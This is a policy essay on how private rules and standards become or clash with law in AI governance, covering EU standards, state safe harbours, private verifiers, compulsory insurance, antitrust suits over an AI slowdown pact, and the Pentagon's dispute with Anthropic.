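American fire and building codes are the most developed example of private rules adopted as law. Insurers and sprinkler makers founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896, and its committees still write the National Electrical Code. Another private body, the International Code Council, writes the model building code that most states use. Committees revise these codes every three years. A state or city then enacts a particular edition, often with local changes, and its inspectors can refuse to let anyone occupy a building that violates it.

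Insurance pricing adds a further incentive. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the standard AI exclusions, grades communities on how well they enforce their building codes, and insurers can charge less where the grade is good. A city with an excellent code but too few inspectors gets a poor grade.

Sales of a private code help to pay for writing it, and adoption into law can reduce that income. In *Veeck* (2002), a federal appeals court held that nobody can own the law and let a man publish two Texas towns' building codes online, although a private body claimed copyright in the text. Adoption also delays updates, because a legislature that has enacted one edition must act again to adopt the next. Enacting all future editions in advance would hand lawmaking power to a private committee, which many state constitutions restrict.

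Delay would be a bigger problem for AI rules, because open source maintainers had already revised half of the recent policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked. A legislature would do better to enact only the parts likely to last, such as the rule that a named person is responsible for the work.

### The EU's late standards

The EU's AI Act uses a looser form of adoption. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write European standards. The European Commission requests a standard, committees draft it, and national members vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators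 must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

Companies may comply in some other way, but they must then prove that they comply, which can be expensive. For example, a company may assess its own biometric identification system only if it applies the standards in full. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and later aimed for the end of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards that explained how. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts.

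Slow private committees thus helped to postpone a public law. Many committee members work for companies that the standards will affect, and some of those companies gain from delay. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, which would have given those companies a reason to draft slowly. Fixed dates are better, although lawmakers have already moved the deadline once and could do so again.

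### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act lets providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, rely on a code of practice to show compliance until standards exist. Independent experts led the drafting, about 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

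A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets the Act's duties, but the code does not create a presumption of compliance, as a harmonised standard would. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine either group up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that obey a website's robots.txt file, so an EU regulator can now ask a signatory why its crawler ignored one. The commitment covers only crawling for training data, not pages that an AI service fetches at a user's request. Researchers could test the commitment's effect by comparing the signatories' crawlers with those of Meta, which did not sign, before and after July 2025 on sites whose robots.txt files block both.

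### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

Colorado enacted the best-known safe harbour for AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law would have imposed a duty of care on companies that built or used high-risk AI systems. According to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk, a company would have had a defence against the state's attorney general if it found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It would also have had to comply with NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or with an equivalent. The company would have had to prove that it met both conditions, and the defence would not have applied to private lawsuits.

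On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement for the Colorado AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also names no framework as a defence, so a company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 only for the legal benefit in Colorado will no longer get it.

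The replacement does give legal effect to a different kind of private text, the acceptable use policy. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates technology that influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempts chatbots and similar tools if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output in those decisions. A provider can meet the policy condition by adding a sentence to its usage policy, and the statute does not expressly require it to enforce that sentence. An employer that set up a chatbot to rank job applicants would still not qualify, so the exemption probably helps providers more than their customers.

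Texas has kept its safe harbour. Its law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Unlike Colorado's repealed defence, this clause does not mention curing the violation.

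Following a framework matters mainly for violations that a company cannot cure and that only an internal review reveals. A company that learns of a violation from a complaint or its own testing escapes liability whether or not it follows a framework. A company can also avoid a penalty by curing a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice.

A court can impose $80,000 to $200,000 for each of those violations. If following the framework costs $50,000 a year and the company risks one such violation at the top rate, the defence saves money only if the yearly chance of that penalty is above 25 percent. Companies that risk many violations, or daily fines of up to $40,000 for continuing ones, have more reason to comply.

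Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law, so the value of the defence also depends on who holds that office. Texans have just elected an attorney general and a governor who have promised to regulate industry more, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. A 2018 Ohio cybersecurity law offers a stronger incentive by giving businesses that follow recognised frameworks a defence against some private lawsuits over data breaches.

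### Custom as evidence of negligence

A private rule can influence a court without any statute. In a negligence case, the usual practice of a trade is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, though not conclusive. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

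An AI company therefore cannot excuse carelessness by showing that its competitors are equally careless. Breaking a private rule does not prove negligence either, though it gives the other side useful evidence. Medicine is a partial exception, because American courts usually judge doctors by what competent doctors do. A medical body's guidance on AI will probably carry more weight in court than a software industry code.

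AI cases have not yet produced a clear example. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but the tribunal did not rely on an industry standard. The English High Court came closer in its 2025 ruling on invented citations, when it reviewed the AI guidance that professional bodies had published for lawyers, though that case concerned discipline rather than compensation.

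Because private rules can be used as evidence in court, a trade association that writes a strict rule helps people to sue the members who fall short of it. Members therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds general doubts about relying on lawsuits. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so courts set few precedents. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and only about half of the money reaches the victims. Yet Ball also describes a private text that changed the law through the courts. In 1964 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, stated that sellers of defective products should be liable no matter how careful they had been. Most states recognised the rule within a few years.

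### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete on cost and method, and the government would withdraw licences from those that failed. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that private bodies can update technical rules faster than a legislature can.

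Ball, a policy researcher, would make participation voluntary. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing a model. Ball would certify companies rather than individual models because models change almost weekly. A threshold based on a model's size may miss new kinds of system, and it comes to cover small firms as computing gets cheaper.

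The protection from lawsuits is the most contested part. Ball compares AI to telephone networks and electricity, noting that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a provider of hosted models can monitor requests, while a phone company does not listen to calls. Ball also acknowledges that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country, so the comparison supports the protection only where certifiers are strict.

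American legislators took up several versions of the idea in 2026:

| Place | Scheme | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Voluntary certification that would shield developers from tort liability | Failed |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Pilot with up to five private verifiers, whose certificates can serve as evidence in court | Signed in May, begins in July 2027 |
| Illinois | Compulsory annual audit of the largest developers | Signed in July, audits begin in January 2028 |
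| Virginia | A state commission studies the model | Under way |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | Compulsory assessment of the very largest developers by licensed verifiers | In House committees |

Connecticut's version is cautious. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's April analysis of the bill (2026), a verifier must define an acceptable level of each risk it covers and propose measurable targets. A developer can use its certificate only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage of the kind the verifier assessed, not against the attorney general. It loses that benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The state can drop a verifier if a certified model causes the harm that certification was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were at fault.

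Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it begins. Few lawsuits will have reached a verdict by then, so the evaluators may learn how many developers joined but not how a certificate affects verdicts.

Illinois went further and became the first state to make audits compulsory, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

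The federal bill would reach fewer companies. To count as "very large", a developer would need $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the tracking service PolicyRisk. The bill would also displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50, another tracker. It could therefore end the Illinois audits before they start. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

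### Developers who choose their own referees

In most of these schemes, developers would select and pay the organisations that judge them, a weakness that law professor Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A verifier that depends on repeat business has reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. A liability shield makes the problem worse, because the developer then needs to do only what earns the certificate.

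Supporters answer that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that spotting leniency takes the same expertise the government is assumed to lack, and that a government with that expertise would have little need for private verifiers. This argument goes too far, because rechecking a sample of a verifier's work takes far fewer experts than doing all of it.

An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, backs the supporters' case. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The same arrangement could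 work for AI audits, though there are far fewer AI developers and qualified auditors. Illinois forbids financial conflicts but still has the developer hire the auditor.

Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has certified the safety of electrical products for over a century and is now paid by manufacturers. Weil answers that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Having manufacturers pay works today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI model can harm people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so customer demand gives developers less reason to seek a strict verifier.

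### Compulsory insurance as the alternative

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as most states require of drivers. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess each developer, set its premium and make cover conditional on safety measures. They would reassess after a major change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. Developers would keep their full legal liability.

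This incentive covers only losses up to the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's average loss is $100,000, so the premium would reflect only a thousandth of the harm. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and awarding punitive damages after near misses. He still thinks insurance is useful because many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against model theft, also reduce the chance of a disaster.

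Ball's history of liability supplies a stronger objection. By the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits had left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day care providers unable to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. If insurance is compulsory, an insurer can stop a company from operating by refusing to cover it. Weil says the system is working if high premiums make a developer change course. That is true only if the premiums reflect the risk, and cyber insurers' crude premiums give reason to doubt that they would.

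Setting the minimum is also harder than Weil suggests. A low minimum would barely affect the richest developers, and no developer could meet a minimum above the most cover that Trout estimates a company can buy. To choose a useful figure in between, a government would have to judge how much harm AI could plausibly cause, but the proposal was supposed to leave that kind of technical judgment to insurers. Compulsory insurance could still be combined with independent audits, and if the insurer chose the auditor, the developer could not pick a lenient one.

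### Who gains power

When a private rule becomes law, the people on its drafting committee gain power over people who are not. In 1980, makers of steel electrical pipe wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipe failed by 394 votes to 390. Because states and cities routinely enacted the code, that vote could shut plastic pipe out of much of the national market. The Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from antitrust law, but only in 1988, eight years after the vote.

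Writing AI standards takes years of meetings, which large companies can fund more easily than open source volunteers or the people an AI system might harm. NIST publishes its finished framework for free, but companies have to buy ISO/IEC 42001. The EU's top court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in free access to them can outweigh the drafters' copyright.

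AI developers can also gain power by writing the rules that a state enforces. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that don't. This makes an internal policy legally enforceable, but a developer that promises less can be fined for less. Illinois built on this approach, and Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The wording a few companies choose could therefore become the standard that courts and other states expect everyone to meet.

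Legislators can limit this by naming a specific edition of a private text, requiring its free publication, and giving affected groups funded seats on the committee. They also need to keep enough staff to reject a bad draft. Without that staff, the government has to choose between enacting what the drafters wrote and leaving the law without the details that companies need to follow it.

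## Where state law limits or overrides private rules

A government can turn a private rule into law, but it can also forbid the rule, dictate how its maker applies it, or refuse to deal with a company that insists on it. The legal constraints depend on who makes the rule. Competitors who write a rule together have to consider antitrust law, platforms in the EU owe duties to their users, and American insurers need state regulators to accept much of their policy wording.

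### Rules that competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. A project that writes an AI rule for its own code faces little antitrust risk, but companies that adopt a rule jointly with their rivals may have to defend it.

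Safety is a weak defence for private rules that restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". It accepted that some ethical rules promote competition and can be lawful under the rule of reason.

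AI companies could therefore defend a shared safety test by showing that it helps customers compare models. They would struggle to defend an agreement to release fewer models by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, even if that were true.

Professional bodies have sometimes avoided antitrust law because it does not apply to states acting as sovereigns. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) narrowed that protection. Dentists elected six of the board's eight members from among practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and they left the market. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market.

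A licensing committee of practising lawyers could face the same problem if it ordered an AI company to stop selling legal advice. The Nebraska Supreme Court would not face this problem, because it acts for the state itself. A committee can protect itself by having such orders reviewed by a state official who does not practise law.

Insurers have more freedom to coordinate because Congress has, since 1945, exempted the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it. This helps explain how competing insurers can use the same standard AI exclusions. The exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), 19 states accused insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, of forcing changes to a standard liability policy. The Supreme Court let part of the case proceed, reasoning that a group can boycott someone by refusing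 unrelated business to win a concession. Reinsurers who used that tactic to spread an AI exclusion would risk a similar antitrust suit.

### The lawsuit over slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to coordinate on slowing AI progress. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, publicly supported it the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors.

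Amodei had asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's answer as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether a joint safety rule is legal.

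The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they accept that each company may slow down on its own and do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Under *Professional Engineers*, good intentions alone would not make an agreement to slow down lawful, so the companies' better defence is probably that they never made one. Several executives can endorse an idea without committing their companies to any limit. The plaintiffs respond that the companies also held regular private meetings from July, but the plaintiffs have not yet proved this.

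The plaintiffs must also show harm. They argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than competition would have required, according to a summary of the complaint in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). They concede in the complaint that this effect has not yet appeared in any product. Measuring it would mean estimating how good the models would otherwise have been.

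The potential cost is large because antitrust law triples damages. Suppose 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a court found that an agreement had cut the value of their subscriptions by 5 percent. The loss would be $12 each, or $120 million a year, and the companies would owe $360 million for each year.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is at an early stage. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court set the first case conference for 23 December.

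### Whether safety talks need an exemption

American companies have little official guidance on working with competitors. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines at the end of the Biden administration and asked in February 2026 what might replace them (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). An article in Lawfare argues that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety, and suggests a safe harbour modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a similar case for joint testing, shared information and pooled resources.

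In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate implies. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The steel pipe makers' campaign against plastic pipe is an example. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the comments without names or a count, so they are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

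An antitrust exemption for AI companies looks unlikely soon. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes similar suspicion in the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

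Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The department can revise these letters quickly if the technology changes, but they do not stop private plaintiffs from suing. This exposure to private suits is the best argument for a statutory exemption, which Congress could limit to sharing test results, security flaws and incident reports. An agreement on the pace of development is harder to justify as a private rule because it directly reduces what customers get. If development should be slower, a government can require that without any agreement between the companies.

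Companies that want a joint AI rule can reduce their antitrust risk by keeping prices and release dates out of their discussions, publishing the rule, and letting each member decide what to release.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of an appeals court opinion.

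The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. Anthropic wanted assurances on the two uses and argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company said the same could happen to any contractor whose views the government disliked.

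A customer who rejects a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, and at the end of February the department reached an agreement with OpenAI that generally allowed lawful uses. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law.

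Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws:

| 2026 | Federal court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the government's measures under challenge there |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, DC | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| August | District court, San Francisco | Held the designation before it unlawful |
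| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, DC | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge found the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and denied it a fair process before acting. The department had kept negotiating for a contract after declaring the company a supply chain risk, which the judge thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

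The appeals court was much more deferential. In April it had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two judges formed the majority in September.

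The different statutes explain part of the conflict, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes. It also reports that Anthropic was considering further review. But the appeals court rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments too, so the courts disagree about more than the wording of two laws. The 180 days had already run out in early September. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

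No court has ordered Anthropic to change its usage policy, but the government has made it expensive for the company to keep its ban on autonomous weapons. The ban matters mainly for military customers, so losing the largest one means it covers much less conduct. Other providers may also hesitate to write similar limits, though this effect will be hard to measure because their contracts are mostly secret.

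### How EU law regulates platforms' rules

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves platforms free to choose most of their rules but regulates how they write and apply them. Platforms must explain in their terms, in plain language, what restrictions they impose and how they enforce them, including by algorithm. They must apply these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. The largest platforms must also publish a summary of their terms.

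Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that removes content or suspends an account must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools. Online platforms, except small ones, must let users complain for free for six months after the decision, and may not leave the handling of complaints entirely to software. A user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

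Courts and regulators have begun to enforce these duties. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, after X made his account harder to find without properly explaining why. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process breached the Act because Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users supply explanations or evidence. That would be a serious problem for someone accused of posting AI-generated work, who may have drafts showing that they made it themselves.

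The same duties cover Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple's "I'll know it when I see it" standard is hard to reconcile with a requirement to write rules clearly, though its rules have been easier to defend since October, when Apple named AI-generated intimate images in them. The duties probably do not apply to a maintainer who closes a pull request, because the project, not GitHub, made that decision. They also fit chatbots poorly, because the Act mainly concerns services that store or spread what users post.

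### When a platform's power is the problem

The Digital Markets Act goes further for a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. It requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU and lets Apple restrict them only as far as strictly necessary to protect the device. Gatekeepers with app stores must also give developers fair terms of access and a way to settle disputes.

This weakens Apple's power to enforce its content rules. In February 2025 the alternative store AltStore PAL began distributing Hot Tub, a pornography app. Apple objected that it would never have allowed the app in its own store, but it could not keep it off European iPhones. If Apple expelled a nudify app from its store, the app's maker could try the same route. Apple still checks apps from other stores for malware, and those stores have their own rules, but the main protection against such apps would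 have to come from laws against sexual images made without consent.

Competition authorities can also stop a dominant company from enforcing an AI rule. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to ban general-purpose AI chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant on the service. Meta said the chatbots strained a system not designed for them. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule, and the European Commission opened its own case. Neither authority had to show that Meta had made an agreement with a rival. A company that controls access to customers therefore takes a legal risk when its AI rule excludes competing products.

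### State review of insurance policies

American insurers generally have to file their policy wording with the regulator of each state where they sell. Some regulators must approve the wording first, while others let insurers use it unless the regulator objects. A regulator can usually refuse wording that is misleading or contrary to public policy, and could object to W.R. Berkley's exclusion for any alleged use of AI on both grounds.

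CSIS reported a high approval rate for AI exclusions, but some of the requests that were not approved may have been pending or withdrawn, so the rate does not show how often regulators refuse exclusions.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers proposed excluding terrorism from commercial policies. By early 2002, 45 states had accepted standard wording for the exclusion, but California and New York were among the few that had not. Their refusal protected many of the buildings most at risk, although insurers could still raise prices or decline to renew. In November 2002 Congress voided the terrorism exclusions then in force and required insurers to offer terrorism cover, with the federal government paying part of the largest losses. Insurers could reinstate an exclusion if the customer agreed or did not pay the extra premium.

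A state that refused AI exclusions might face the same choice between losing insurers and sharing the cost. Businesses could still end up with the exclusion, because surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks that ordinary insurers decline, usually do not have to file their wording. State review is therefore best at removing unclear clauses, and it cannot force an insurer to cover a risk it does not want.

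### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

The influence of private rule makers also changes when public rules disappear. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from those states.

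An executive order cannot itself displace a state law. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or valid federal law can do that. But the administration can influence states by suing them. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced the law with a narrower one the following month. Colorado's legislators had been arguing over the law since 2024, so the lawsuit was probably only one reason for the change.

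Congress has not passed a general preemption law. The FRONTIER Act, still in House committees, would displace the Illinois audits, but the revenue threshold for its own assessments would be ten times as high. If the bill passed in that form, a developer with $2 billion in revenue could lose its state audit duty without gaining a federal one.

### Whether private rules fill the gap

Private bodies sometimes write rules where governments have failed to. The Forest Stewardship Council began in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio summit could not agree on a binding forest treaty. It now certifies roughly 4 percent of the world's forests. Certification spread furthest where customers cared and landowners could comply cheaply, so most of the certified land is in Europe and North America, although the campaign behind the scheme was largely about tropical forests.

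Many private AI rules would survive without any state AI law because the bodies that make them suffer the harm themselves. Curl stopped paying for security reports and arXiv limited submissions in order to protect their volunteers. A journal that rejects papers with invented references is protecting its reputation.

The evidence is less encouraging for rules that protect other people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared American chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, an industry code on safety and the environment, with companies that did not. Members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and the industry association had no effective penalty for members that did little. Companies may have joined because they had worse reputations to repair, but even so, there is no sign that the code replaced regulation.

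Private commitments also seem to work better when public inspectors are active. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial sites that had promised the US Environmental Protection Agency to audit themselves. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely to keep it if they were explicitly threatened with punishment when they made it.

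Several private AI rules depend on public law. Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies, and new laws on intimate images contributed to the decision. Insurers ask about AI because courts can order their customers to pay damages. A company that follows a NIST framework to gain protection under Texas law would lose that reason to follow it if Congress overrode the law. Government inaction can also weaken companies' internal policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, citing slow government action on safety as one reason.

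A private rule can make a public one less likely. In survey experiments on environmental policy with activists, officials and members of the public, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*) found that modest voluntary steps by companies reduced support for stricter laws. AI companies that publish a weak joint standard might reduce support for stricter laws in the same way, even if the standard doesn't change what they do.

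If Congress displaces the Illinois audit requirement before audits begin in January 2028, researchers could study how far private rules replace public ones. They could count how many of the developers the requirement would have covered still hire an independent auditor and publish the findings. Developers in the EU, which would keep its own duties, would be a poor comparison because most of the large ones operate in both places. It would be better to compare the same companies' behaviour before and after the federal law passes, but someone would need to start recording it now.
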